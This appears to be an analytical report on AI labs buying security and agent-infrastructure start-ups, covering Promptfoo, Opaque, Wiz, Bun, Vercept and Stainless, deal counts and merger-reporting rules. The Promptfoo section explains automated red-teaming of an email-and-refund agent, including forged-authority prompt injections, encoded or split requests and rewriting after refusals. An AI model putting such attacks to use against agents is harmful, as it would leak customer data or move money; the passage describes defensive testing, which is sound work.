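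The share could be even smaller when measured by money spent. Pipeline Road puts the price of io, the hardware company, at $6.5 billion. The higher of the two Promptfoo valuations that the press has attributed to PitchBook is $119 million. If OpenAI paid that much, it spent less than 2% of what it paid for io. The comparison is rough because neither Promptfoo's price nor Opaque's is public.

### Who buys AI-security start-ups

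Established security or networking companies, not AI labs, have bought most of the well-known AI-security start-ups sold since 2024.

| Start-up | Buyer | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | August 2024 |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 |
| Apex Security | Tenable | May 2025 |
| Invariant Labs | Snyk | June 2025 |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | August 2025 |
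| Aim Security | Cato Networks | September 2025 |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 |
| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | September 2025 |
| SPLX | Zscaler | November 2025 |
| Koi | Palo Alto Networks | February 2026 |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | March 2026 |
| Antimatter | Databricks | March 2026 |
| Opaque | Anthropic | October 2026 |

Labs bought two of these 14 start-ups (14%), security and networking companies bought 11, and Databricks bought one. Nobody knows the total number of sales, since small start-ups can be sold with little publicity, and a list of prominent companies over-represents buyers that publicise their deals. The list is probably least complete for 2026. If it is missing ten sales from that year, all to security companies, the labs' share falls to 8% (2 ÷ 24).

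Security companies dominate these purchases for good reasons. They already sell to the departments that buy security software, so they can offer a start-up's product to thousands of customers soon after buying it. They can also sell it to customers of every lab, whereas a business that uses several labs' models may hesitate to buy its security tools from one of them. Security companies can also pay well. Kovacs's article links to a report that Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy Koi for about $400 million.

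The pattern is a further reason not to read much into the fact that no lab bought a particular start-up, since an AI-security start-up with an excellent product would most likely be bought by a company like Cisco or CrowdStrike, or stay independent. A sale to a security company doesn't prove that the product worked either, because those buyers have commercial reasons to want an AI product quickly, particularly once their competitors have one. Five of the 14 sales came within two months of each other in 2025.

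### The chance that a lab buys a particular start-up

One can estimate the yearly chance that a lab buys a given AI-security start-up by dividing the number of purchases in a year by the number of start-ups a lab could have bought. OpenAI and Anthropic made two such purchases in 2026 and none in the three years before. The number of start-ups has no agreed figure. It depends on whether one includes companies that only added an AI feature to an older security product, and on how one treats those that have raised no money or have quietly closed. The table shows the estimated chance for several possible totals.

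| Number of AI-security start-ups | Chance in 2026 | Average yearly chance, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 1% |
| 100 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 1% | 0.25% |
| 400 | 0.5% | 0.13% |

Even if the labs had made as many secret purchases as public ones, a start-up's chance of being bought by a lab in 2026 would be only 2%, assuming there were 200 start-ups. A start-up with a constant 1% chance each year would have about a 5% chance of being bought within five years.

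Because labs buy so few start-ups, a year without a purchase is very weak evidence that a start-up has not solved its problem. Suppose again that 10% of start-ups have solved their problem and that labs are three times as likely to buy those. If labs buy 1% of all start-ups in a year, they buy 2.5% of those with a solution and about 0.83% of the rest. By Bayes' rule, a start-up that no lab buys that year has a 9.8% probability of having a solution, almost the same as the initial 10%. For a purchased start-up the probability is 25%, which depends on the ratio between the two purchase rates and not on how high they are.

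No purchases of strict safety start-ups have been observed, but the real chance of one may still be above zero. A rule of thumb in statistics is that, after no events in *n* trials, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. If 50 safety start-ups had each operated for one year without being bought, the yearly chance of purchase for each could still be as high as about 6%. The rule assumes that the outcomes are independent, but these aren't quite independent because two labs make nearly all the decisions.

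### Deals that the counts miss

These deals are hard to count, largely because it is unclear what qualifies as a purchase. In August 2025, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had hired Humanloop's founders and most of its staff without acquiring the company's assets, but Crunchbase counts this as an acquisition. Similarly, OpenClaw's creator joined OpenAI while the software stayed open source, and Pipeline Road calls that an acqui-hire. If these people had changed jobs one at a time, without an announcement, no database would have recorded anything, though the labs would have gained much the same expertise.

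Acquisition totals usually also exclude licence-and-hire deals, even very large ones. After OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf collapsed, Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to license the company's technology and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. A strict count of Google's acquisitions would exclude this deal, even though Google gained the people it wanted most. Google had made a similar deal the year before with Character.AI, a chatbot company.

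Labs can also buy through other companies. *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI's deployment arm, which helps businesses use AI, was making its second purchase since May. Anthropic formed Ode, a services company, with outside investors and a $1.5 billion commitment. *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* (Millward, 2026) reported that Ode bought Fractional AI in May 2026 and Casper Studios in August. Counting these four deals would raise the total from 26 to 30 and lower the security share slightly, to 7%, since both buyers help companies use AI. The case for leaving them out is that Ode's other investors also have a stake in what it buys.

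Some deals involve only part of a company. The Information's *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition* reported that OpenAI obtained a start-up's patents after failing to buy the start-up. Such a deal doesn't fit neatly into a database of company sales.

Deal databases can miss even ordinary purchases. Mergr's *OpenAI Mergers & Acquisitions* listed five OpenAI purchases, the latest from 3 December 2025, whereas Crunchbase's yearly figures add up to 11 by the end of that year. Mergr's *Anthropic Acquires Bun* describes that deal as Anthropic's first in software, so Mergr evidently leaves out Humanloop.

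Databases can also contain deals that never happened. On 13 August 2026, the day Dina reported that Anthropic was in talks with Decart, SignalBase's *Anthropic Acquires Decart for $6.0B* (2026) described the purchase as complete, confirmed by the companies and approved by regulators. SignalBase's *Hippocratic AI Acquires OpenAI* (2026) reported that a health-care start-up had bought OpenAI for an undisclosed amount. The OpenAI entry is obviously false, but a researcher who downloaded thousands of rows might not notice the Decart one.

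Prices are no more reliable. Kovacs cited PitchBook as valuing Promptfoo at $86 million after its July 2025 funding round, while Security Boulevard cited the same firm for $119 million, which is 38% higher. The articles also give different sizes for the round, $18.4 million and $22 million, although it was less than a year old.

### Reporting rules and antitrust scrutiny

US merger filings may not cover all of these deals. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the buyer and seller must report large purchases to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. In 2026 the requirement starts at $133.9 million. For deals between that figure and $535.5 million, it also depends on the size of the two companies, so a buyer may not have to report the purchase of a start-up with few assets and little revenue.

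Many start-up purchases therefore fall outside the rule. Both of Promptfoo's valuations are below $133.9 million, although OpenAI may have paid more. The purchase of Coefficient Bio could have been exempt even at the much higher price reported in The Information's *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million*. According to PrivSource, a deal database, Anthropic paid entirely in stock and the company had fewer than ten employees. A company that small may have had too few assets for the rule to apply, though cash from investors counts as an asset.

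The agencies keep these notifications confidential, so the government can know about a deal that is missing from every public count. Outsiders sometimes get a hint from the announcement. OpenAI's purchase of Pierre, for example, depended on regulatory approvals, which may mean the price was above the reporting threshold, but lawyers also routinely include such conditions.

The FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to disclose deals that this system had not required them to report. *Non-HSR Reported Acquisitions by Select Technology Platforms, 2010–2019* (2021), the resulting study, found 616 worth more than $1 million each, or about 12 per company per year. In 94 cases the deal was above the size threshold but was exempt. Nine more would have crossed the threshold if the price had included deferred or conditional payments to founders and key employees.

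That last finding is especially relevant to acqui-hires, where much of the money can depend on people staying. The other findings apply less well to AI labs. The five companies were older and richer than OpenAI and Anthropic are, and "unreported" meant only that the agencies had not been notified. Journalists had covered some of those deals at the time. The study suggests that government filings would be a poor basis for counting start-up purchases, but it does not estimate how many the labs have hidden.

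Licence-and-hire deals can avoid notification however large they are. The Act applies to purchases of shares and assets, not to hiring. A non-exclusive licence, which leaves the start-up free to license its technology to others, generally doesn't count as buying an asset. In December 2025, for example, Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence from the chip start-up Groq and hired its founder and other staff, while Groq continued as a separate company. CNBC put the deal's value at about $20 billion, roughly 150 times the reporting threshold.

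Competition authorities can investigate a deal even if they were not notified of it, and can ask a court to undo it if it harms competition. In June 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that the FTC was examining whether Microsoft had structured its Inflection deal to avoid a review. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was looking at Google's agreement with Character.AI. By September 2026, as Dotan and colleagues noted, the department had also turned its attention to Nvidia's deal with Groq, another that works like a merger without being called one. Nvidia is a chip company and not one of the labs counted here, but a ruling against it would affect any lab that uses the same structure.

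Such scrutiny could also distort the counts. If it makes licence-and-hire deals riskier, labs may go back to buying companies outright, and recorded purchases would rise even if labs were absorbing no more start-ups than before.

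## Security companies that labs have bought

The labs are known to have bought two security companies, Promptfoo and Opaque. Promptfoo's software attacks an AI application before it goes into service, to find its weaknesses. Opaque's software protects the data an application uses while it runs, and records what the application did. No other purchase by OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025 or 2026 was clearly a security purchase. The closest is Humanloop, whose tools were mostly related to quality, though Mind the Product's *Anthropic buys Humanloop talent, spending on data centres to reach $3 trillion* (2025) lists "safety workflows" among them.

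### Promptfoo

Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024. Its main product is a free, open-source program for automated red-teaming, and it also sells a version for large companies.

Automated red-teaming starts with a description of the target. In the earlier example of an agent that reads a sales team's email, looks up customers and issues refunds, the developer tells the testing tool what the agent is for, what it can do and what it must never do. A language model then writes attacks based on that description. It might test the rule against leaking customer data with an email from a supposed auditor who asks for the full customer list, and the refund limit with a complaint that has a forged note from the finance director at the bottom.

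The tool then disguises each attack in different ways. It can translate a request into another language, encode it so that a simple filter won't recognise it, or spread it over several harmless-looking messages. Fifty attacks with ten disguises each make 500 tests. In some attacks, a second model reads the agent's refusal, rewrites the request and tries again.

The developer runs all this against a copy of the agent that has fake customers and no real money, and the tool records every reply and action. Simple software checks can score some results, such as whether the agent called the refund function or included a fake customer's name in an outgoing email. Other results need judgement, such as whether a reply gives away too much about a customer's account, so another language model grades these against written criteria. The developer gets a success rate for each kind of attack and a transcript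 of each successful attack, fixes what they can and runs the tests again.

The grading model makes mistakes, and they matter more when successful attacks are rare. Suppose the tool runs 2,000 attacks and 40 of them succeed. A grader that catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 2% of the failures will report 36 real problems and 39 false ones. More than half of the reported problems are false, and four real ones are missing, so somebody still has to read the transcripts.

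Chance also makes testing difficult, because a model can respond differently to the same message each time. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.95²⁰). A developer who tries it 20 times could easily conclude that the agent is safe, but an attacker can keep sending it until it works.

Even a perfect testing tool would only find weaknesses, which the developer would still have to defend against. If Promptfoo solved a hard problem, it was finding prompt injections cheaply and at scale, which is easier than stopping them.

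OpenAI said that over 25% of Fortune 500 companies use Promptfoo. *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo for Agent Security*, a short analysis by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, repeats the Promptfoo team's figures of more than 350,000 developers in total and 130,000 active each month. Sacra concludes from these figures that the deal was more than a small acqui-hire. That seems right, since a lab that only wanted the engineers would gain little from the product's user base.

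The Fortune 500 figure might include companies where only one engineer tried the program, since anybody can download it. Neither figure shows how many companies pay, or how many run the tests before every release. Use of a free tool is better evidence that companies are interested in such tests than that they require them, although Ashley, the analyst whom Security Boulevard quoted, took the adoption as evidence that large companies already required them.

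Insight Partners and Andreessen Horowitz, two large venture-capital firms, had backed the 2025 funding round that led to Promptfoo's $119 million valuation.

OpenAI said it wanted to build automated security tests into Frontier. The tests would cover prompt injections, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), data leaks, misuse of tools and breaches of the operator's policies. OpenAI also planned to connect the tests to the software that developers already work in.

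Webster and D'Angelo's team was to join OpenAI, which promised to keep building the open-source project alongside the paid features in Frontier. The announcement and press coverage date from March 2026, before the deal had closed, so they can't show whether OpenAI has kept that promise. The project's public code repository is a better source because it records every change and who made it. Readers could use it to check whether OpenAI's engineers still add new kinds of attack to the free version or save them for Frontier, and whether the tool supports new models from Anthropic and Google as quickly as OpenAI's own. The number of changes alone would be weak evidence, because small repairs can continue long after the important work has moved elsewhere.

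### Whether a lab's testing tool can be neutral

Promptfoo became known for testing models from any provider. Sacra warns that under OpenAI's ownership it "may look less neutral" to businesses that use several providers' models.

These businesses have two reasons to worry. The first is that OpenAI could favour its own models without falsifying any results. It could be slow to add an attack that works well against its models, or put more effort into attacks that work against Claude. A business that compared the two would then get a misleading answer, even though each test was genuine. The second is confidentiality. A red-teaming report lists ways to break into a company's systems. If the company uses a hosted version of the tool, it may be giving that list to a firm that competes with its AI supplier, and perhaps with the company itself.

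OpenAI has a reasonable reply to the first worry. Promptfoo's code is public, so customers can read the tests, write new ones and choose which model does the grading. If OpenAI neglected the project, others could copy the code and continue developing it. And if people caught OpenAI rigging the tests, they would stop trusting Promptfoo, which would then lose most of its value.

The reply is weaker for the paid and hosted products, because outsiders can't inspect software that runs on OpenAI's servers. It also doesn't address what may be the larger problem. Frontier's customers will use OpenAI's tests to decide whether agents running on OpenAI's platform are safe, and OpenAI makes money when those agents go into service. Those customers would be wise to have a second tool or an outside firm repeat the most important tests.

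Researchers could check the open-source version for bias without relying on either side's claims. Old releases of an open-source program usually stay available, so a researcher could run the last version from before the sale and a current one against the same set of models. If the newer version found relatively fewer problems in OpenAI's models and more in other companies' models, that would be a warning sign, though OpenAI's models might also have improved. To tell the difference, the researcher would have to include some older models that hadn't changed.

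### Opaque Systems

Opaque came out of a research laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021 to address a gap in ordinary encryption. Companies routinely encrypt data on disks and on its way across a network, but a program normally has to decrypt data to work with it. The decrypted data stays in the computer's memory while the program runs, and an administrator or intruder can read it there.

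Confidential computing closes this gap with a trusted execution environment, a protected area in which the processor encrypts everything it keeps in memory. The key never leaves the chip, so the server's owner sees only scrambled data. But a customer far away can't see whether a server really has such a chip, or what software is running on it. Hardware attestation lets the customer check:

1. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software in the protected area. Changing even one character of the software would change the fingerprint.
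2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
3. The customer's computer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, and compares the fingerprint with that of the version the customer approved.
4. If both checks succeed, the customer's computer sends the key that unlocks the data.

Opaque built a product for businesses around this process. In Pulse 2.0's interview *OPAQUE*, chief executive Aaron Fulkerson says the system attests the hardware and code before any sensitive data goes in, enforces the company's access rules while the agent runs, and afterwards provides hardware-signed logs. He gives the example of a bank that uses agents on bond-trading data and needs proof that the data never left a particular country.

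Opaque (2026) launched version 3.0 of its platform on 23 June, extending the method to the identity and actions of agents. A new open standard, Agent Manifest, records what an agent is, who approved it, what it may use and which rules apply to it. Opaque also released a protected version of the Model Context Protocol, the standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside tools.

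Suppose an insurer approves an agent to read claims and draft replies but not to export files. If someone alters the agent's code, its fingerprint no longer matches the approved version's and it gets no data. If the unaltered agent tries to export a file, Opaque's system blocks the attempt and signs a record of it. An auditor can verify that record later without trusting the insurer or Opaque.

This protects against a dishonest server owner, and the access rules also limit what a hijacked agent can do. Fulkerson argued that companies pay too much attention to whether a model responds correctly and too little to what it could reach: "Behavior can be tuned. Access must be enforced." The argument is sound, but access rules don't stop an attacker from misusing access that the agent needs for its work. In that case, the hardware will sign an accurate log of the approved agent leaking the data.

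Customers still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose key makes the signature meaningful, and whoever wrote the access rules. Fulkerson's claim to Pulse 2.0, "We don't ask anyone to trust. We prove," is therefore too strong. Researchers have also extracted secrets from several generations of these chips, for example by tampering with the memory or measuring how long operations take. Most such attacks are difficult and some require physical access to the machine, so the technology still makes spying on customers much harder.

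It is less clear who used Opaque's products. In February Opaque (2026) named Anthropic, the software company ServiceNow, the consultancy Accenture and the finance company Encore Capital as "customers and partners", without indicating which were which. In May SiliconANGLE's *Opaque buys post-quantum cryptographic AI tech from Abu Dhabi’s TII* (2026) listed all four as customers. Anthropic was probably a customer, but it could have been a technical partner that paid nothing. In June Opaque claimed "active engagements" with major financial institutions and software companies, which could mean anything from a trial to a large contract.

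Opaque's performance figures are also hard to use. SiliconANGLE's *Opaque introduces confidential AI platform with end-to-end privacy and compliance guarantees* (2025) repeated the company's claims that customers could deploy AI four to five times faster and cut deployment costs by 67%. Those figures mean little unless we know which projects Opaque compared. They also describe how quickly a company's lawyers and security staff approve a project, and approval could become much faster without the data becoming any safer.

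In February 2026, Opaque sold about 8% of the company to investors for $24 million, which valued it at about $300 million. It had raised $55.5 million in total. The funding announcement did not list Anthropic among the investors.

LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026), a French trade report of 14 October, gives the fullest account of Anthropic's aim, which was to add confidential computing to the security of agents' workflows. It also raises the possibility of homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. Opaque had bought such technology from an Abu Dhabi research institute in May, for use in training models. The method removes the need to trust a chip, but running a large model with it is too slow for most purposes.

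Anthropic had already been working on confidential computing. Its research on confidential inference describes a design in which a key server determines whether a machine is trustworthy enough to receive decrypted data. Anthropic was also exploring ways for outside parties to check the code and run their own key servers. The research also covers protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. Opaque's engineers could help with either task. A lab that already understands the field can better judge what it is buying, but it is also more likely to be buying experienced staff to speed up work it could do itself.

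Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), published six weeks before the LeMagIT report, explains that many business customers don't want Anthropic to keep their data, but that the lab can't easily detect misuse, such as an attacker using a stolen account, without monitoring traffic. Anthropic's solution was to store the data in cloud systems that the customer controls. Confidential computing could take this further, because a misuse detector could run inside protected hardware and report only suspicious cases, so no one at Anthropic would see the rest. This would be a good reason to want Opaque, but the connection is inferred from the timing and the technology.

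### Whether Anthropic bought Opaque or hired its team

Reports of the deal differ. Kovacs reported on 19 October that Anthropic had acquired Opaque Systems. LeMagIT wrote that Anthropic was absorbing Opaque's technologies and teams. The Japanese security news article *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得* (三村, 2026) reported that Anthropic was taking on the team while Opaque moved towards closing, and that the open-source work would continue.

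These accounts can all be true. Help Net Security's *Anthropic acquires Vercept to expand the capabilities of AI computer use* reported both the acquisition and Vercept's plan to wind down its product within weeks. Anthropic could have bought all of Opaque's shares and then decided to close the business. It could have bought the code and patents and hired the staff, leaving the old company to pay its debts and dissolve. Or it could have hired the staff and taken a licence. A journalist might reasonably call any of these an acquisition.

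The trade reports don't establish who now owns Opaque's shares and patents, and Anthropic or Opaque would have to disclose that to settle the question. The reports do indicate that Anthropic obtained Opaque's technology and at least much of its team, and that Opaque is probably ending its independent business. Opaque belongs in the count of 26 purchases either way, but under a stricter count, Promptfoo might be the only security company that either lab has bought.

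Even the team may not have moved as a whole. In June, one of Opaque's three co-founders, Raluca Ada Popa, was leading security research at Google DeepMind, one of Anthropic's main rivals, and another, Ion Stoica, was a Berkeley professor. The third, Rishabh Poddar, was Opaque's chief technology officer. Imran Siddique, who created the open-source toolkit behind Agent Manifest while at Microsoft, had only recently joined Opaque. If Anthropic mainly wanted expertise, Poddar, Siddique and the engineers would matter more than the better-known Popa and Stoica.

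From the outside, Opaque didn't look like a failing company, though closing so soon after raising money could suggest that it was. It bought technology in May, launched version 3.0 in June, planned general release for July and announced a fellowship programme that would take applications in August. But companies in trouble also launch products, and Opaque's revenue isn't public. Knowing the sale price would help, but it might not settle the question. If Anthropic paid $100 million, for example, that would be only a third of the February valuation but more than investors had put in altogether.

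A closure would also make the neutrality problem worse. In June, Opaque had written that "how the industry verifies AI should not belong to any one vendor". Other companies can still use and develop Agent Manifest, because Opaque released it as open source. But the standard needs a working system to enforce it in hardware, and customers who had chosen Opaque's system would have to replace it or hope that Anthropic offered something similar. Businesses that run another lab's models might not be able to use Anthropic's version.

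### Wiz

Google's purchase of Wiz was far larger than either of these deals and had much less to do with AI models. Four Israeli entrepreneurs founded Wiz in 2020 to find weaknesses in the systems that companies run on rented cloud servers. Its software connects to a customer's cloud account and examines copies of the disks, so the customer doesn't have to install anything on each machine. It then looks for dangerous combinations. For example, an outdated program on a server may not be urgent to fix unless anyone on the internet can reach the server and it also holds a password to the customer database.

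Wiz had about half of the Fortune 100 as customers. They pay for a product they rely on every day, so the figure is stronger evidence of value than Promptfoo's share of the Fortune 500. Investors valued Wiz at $12 billion in a funding round in May 2024. That July it turned down a reported $23 billion offer from Google, and in March 2025 it agreed to sell to Google for $32 billion, about 2.7 times its May 2024 valuation. The valuation in a company's last funding round can therefore be a very poor guide to its eventual price, which is a reason for caution with the figures for Promptfoo and Opaque.

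Google bought Wiz for its cloud division, which competes with Amazon and Microsoft. The division was already buying security companies before the current demand for AI agents. In 2022, it bought Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, for $5.4 billion. Wiz can find AI services in a customer's cloud account and check how well the customer has protected them, but this is one of its many features. Google would have had good reasons to buy Wiz even if it had never trained a model, so the purchase provides almost no evidence about how Google DeepMind approaches safety.

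Wiz's customers had the same worry as Promptfoo's, because many of them keep their systems on Amazon's or Microsoft's servers. Google promised that Wiz would keep working with all the major clouds. It has an unusually strong incentive to keep that promise, since a version of Wiz that worked only on Google's cloud would lose much of the business Google paid $32 billion for. OpenAI has a weaker incentive to keep Promptfoo working with other labs' models, because Promptfoo cost far less than Wiz and could still be useful inside Frontier if every user of those models left.

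### What announcements and trade reports can establish

Company announcements are reliable about simple facts that would be hard to get wrong and embarrassing to misstate. For example, they are good evidence that OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, planned to put Promptfoo's tools into Frontier and publicly committed itself to the open-source project. Even if nobody can enforce that commitment, it is useful because users can cite it if OpenAI later neglects the project.

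Trade reports add most when a journalist has information from outside the two companies, such as PitchBook's estimate of Promptfoo's value, although the two published versions of that estimate disagree. Much of the remaining coverage repeats what the companies supplied. OpenAI, Security Boulevard and Sacra all give the figure of 25% of the Fortune 500, but it almost certainly comes from Promptfoo's own records, so the three reports count as one piece of evidence. SiliconANGLE's report that Opaque was worth $300 million adds little to Opaque's own announcement from three months earlier.

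Claims can also become more definite when they are repeated. Opaque referred to "customers and partners", but SiliconANGLE called them customers. SiliconANGLE may have confirmed this with the companies, but a reader can't tell. The difference matters because a purchase by a long-standing customer is better evidence that the product worked than a purchase by a company that had only helped with a standard.

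None of the coverage includes a test of either company's technology. A useful test of Promptfoo would compare how many known weaknesses it and competing tools find in the same agent. A test of Opaque would need outside experts to try to read protected data or forge a signed log. The number of users, the money invested and a lab's interest all make it more likely that the products were good, but a rival's product could still have been better.

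Anthropic's accounts may eventually provide a little more detail about the Opaque purchase, now that the company is listed on the stock market. On 20 November 2026 it announced that it had completed the listing, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. But even if Anthropic paid the full $300 million for Opaque, that would be only about 0.3% of the share sale, so the purchase may well be too small to appear separately.

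## Agent-infrastructure companies that labs have bought

OpenAI and Anthropic have bought agent-infrastructure companies about four times as often as security companies. Suppose a business asks an agent to repair a program that issues refunds. The agent writes new code, checks it for mistakes with tools like Astral's and runs it in a runtime like Bun. To look up a payment, it uses a connector like those Stainless generated. If the payment company offers no connector, the agent has to click through a website as a person would, which is what Vercept worked on. A programmer then reviews the changes in a window that may use Pierre's software.

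The labs have bought eight agent-infrastructure companies. These five purchases have unusually good public records of what the buyer already had and what happened to the product.

### Bun

JavaScript code needs a runtime, a program that translates the code and carries it out. Anthropic wrote Claude Code in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so it needs a runtime too. Bun can pack a program and its runtime into a single file that works even on a computer with no JavaScript software, and Anthropic sends Claude Code to millions of users in this form. Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, wrote "If Bun breaks, Claude Code breaks" in his announcement of the sale.

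Bun also runs the code that agents write. An agent may run a project's tests a hundred times during one job, so a runtime that starts two seconds faster would save more than three minutes.

Anthropic clearly depended on Bun before buying it. Willison noted on the day of the announcement that Anthropic had adopted Bun for Claude Code five months earlier, in July 2025. Anthropic credited Claude Code's new installer to its collaboration with Bun. For several months, Bun's engineers had also prioritized problems that the Claude Code team reported.

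When Anthropic bought Bun, it gained the engineers who understood the code and a lasting say in what they worked on. It already had some say, but only for as long as Bun's owners allowed it. Anthropic didn't need to buy the company to get the code, because Bun's licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the software without paying for it.

Before Anthropic bought it, Bun had raised $26 million and had no revenue. When asked how it would make money, the company usually said it would eventually sell cloud hosting. Building that business would have taken engineers away from the runtime, a core part of Claude Code. A rival lab might also have bought Bun and employed the people who maintained the runtime, since Sumner discussed joining many of Anthropic's competitors before choosing Anthropic.

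Bun had enough money to run for more than four years, though, and its downloads grew 25% in October 2025 to over 7.2 million a month, so it was not failing. The purchase looks most like an attempt to protect a tool that Anthropic couldn't easily do without, as Willison later concluded.

Other coding agents, including OpenCode and Factory's, use Bun, so Anthropic now employs the maintainers of software inside its competitors' products. Anthropic promised to keep Bun open source, and Sumner promised that the same team would keep working on it in public. As with Promptfoo, competitors could continue from the existing code if the buyer broke its promises, but they would need to find engineers to maintain it.

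### Vercept and the problem of operating a screen

An agent that uses a program through its screen works in a loop:

1. The computer sends the model a screenshot.
2. The model identifies what is on the screen and chooses an action.
3. The model replies with that action, such as a click 1,412 pixels from the left and 688 from the top.
4. The computer carries out the action and takes another screenshot.

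At each turn of the loop, the model has to read small text, tell a greyed-out button from a working one and give an exact position for its click. If a button is 20 pixels wide and the model misjudges its centre by 15 pixels, the click lands on whatever is beside it, which in a row of icons could be "delete" instead of "save".

Agents have difficulty using a screen because it keeps changing. A page may still be loading when the agent clicks, or a pop-up may cover the button. The agent has to detect that nothing happened and try again. But if the button issues a refund and the page is just slow, a second click could send the money twice.

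Former researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, founded Vercept in 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic acquires AI startup Vercept to enhance Claude's computer use features* (2026) reported that the company had raised more than $50 million from investors including Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Its product, Vy, carried out tasks on a user's computer and adjusted its methods based on how the user did them. A cloud version could operate a remote MacBook, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic acquires computer-use AI startup Vercept*.

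Claude had been poor at operating a screen, but it had improved enormously by the time Anthropic bought Vercept. One would expect it to have still been poor if Anthropic bought the company for a solution to these problems. Anthropic's announcement of the purchase said that its Sonnet models' scores on OSWorld, a benchmark that sets tasks in real applications such as spreadsheets and browsers, rose from under 15% in late 2024 to 72.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, released shortly before the purchase. OSWorld's developers had found that people completed about 72% of the tasks. They revised the benchmark in 2025, so the early and late scores aren't strictly comparable, but the revision could hardly account for most of the rise.

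Anthropic therefore made this progress without Vercept's team. Much work remained, because a model that fails more than a quarter of its tasks isn't reliable enough for most businesses. Suppose every task takes 20 steps, one mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that completes 15% of tasks gets 91% of its steps right, because 0.91²⁰ is about 0.15. Completing 72.5% takes 98.4% accuracy per step, and completing 90% takes 99.5%, so going from 72.5% to 90% requires cutting mistakes per step by about two-thirds.

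Vercept could have helped with that. It might have had a better method of locating small buttons, or a good way of learning from demonstrations. Its experience with Macs could also have been useful, because OSWorld's main set of tasks runs on Linux and a high score there doesn't guarantee good results on a Mac. It also had experienced researchers, including co-founder Ross Girshick, who is well known for methods that find objects in images, a problem close to finding buttons on a screen.

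Anthropic's announcement refers mainly to the researchers. It describes their expertise as relevant to "some of the hardest problems we're working on", which implies they were still unsolved. It gives no test results for Vercept's technology and mentions no plan to put it into Claude. Vy was to close on 25 March 2026, a month after the announcement, and SiliconANGLE reported that Vercept was advising its users to switch to Claude.

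All this is more consistent with buying a team than with buying a solution. Researchers' pay also supports that reading. Meta had already hired another Vercept co-founder, Matt Deitke, in 2025. The New York Times reported that Meta offered him about $250 million over four years, roughly five times what Vercept had raised from investors. At that level of pay, buying a whole company may be a cheap way to hire several researchers.

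SiliconANGLE suggested that Anthropic was also partly responding to the success of OpenClaw, a desktop agent whose creator had just joined OpenAI. That would explain the timing, but not whether Anthropic wanted the team or a finished method, since a lab under pressure from a competitor might want either.

Vercept may have had a valuable method that Anthropic later used to train Claude, where nobody outside the company could see it. Higher OSWorld scores since the purchase would not prove this, because Anthropic's score had been rising by an average of 3.6 points a month for 16 months and further gains were likely with or without Vercept. A technical paper that traced an improvement to Vercept's method and measured how Claude performed without it would be better evidence.

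### Stainless and its other customers

A company that runs an online service usually publishes a description of its API, the set of requests that other programs can send to the service. A payment company's description might list a request that creates a refund and requires a payment number and an amount. A programmer could write code to send that request directly, but the code would also have to prove who is asking, handle dropped connections and interpret the reply.

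Stainless automated this work. Its software read the API description and a settings file where the customer named the commands, then generated a library for each programming language, so a Python programmer could create a refund with one short command. When the customer changed its API, Stainless updated the libraries.

The same description could also produce a connector for agents that use the Model Context Protocol. The connector gives the model a tool for each type of request, with a name, an explanation and a list of the information the tool needs. To issue a refund, an agent selects the refund tool and fills in the payment number and amount, which is far more reliable than finding the right button on a website. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for the purchase, saying that agents are "only as useful as what they can connect to".

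OpenAI and Google were customers too, as were Cloudflare, Replicate and Runway, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic has acquired the dev tools startup used by OpenAI* (2026). Before it was signed, The Information pointed out that the deal could take a supplier away from Anthropic's rivals. OpenAI and Google would then have to find another or write their own libraries.

OpenAI's history with Stainless gives some idea of how much work it takes a lab to build and maintain its own libraries. A customer story on Stainless's website, *OpenAI makes artificial intelligence accessible to millions*, describes how an OpenAI engineer first spent a month or two building a Python library, which other staff then maintained part-time. For another programming language, OpenAI used a free tool to generate the library, but customers complained that it couldn't display a model's answer while the model was still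 writing it. OpenAI estimated that supporting four or five languages properly would take two or three full-time developers. The story is an advertisement for Stainless, so it may overstate the work involved.

Even that estimate is small compared with the price. The Information reported that Anthropic was in talks to pay at least $300 million. If a developer costs $1 million a year, a generous assumption, losing Stainless would cost OpenAI up to $3 million a year, which would take a century to reach $300 million. If ten rivals each lost that much, their combined losses would take ten years to reach the same amount. Anthropic would also gain much less than its rivals lost, because the money OpenAI spends on developers does not go to Anthropic.

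Delay could have hurt the rivals more than expense. If a lab's libraries don't support a new model's features for weeks after launch, some programmers will choose another model. The public release history of OpenAI's Python library gives no sign of such delays. OpenAI (2026) released 19 versions from January to April 2026, before the sale, and 48 from June to September. The increase doesn't prove that the library got better, since some of the later versions may have fixed faults caused by the change of supplier, but it does show that OpenAI could still update the library.

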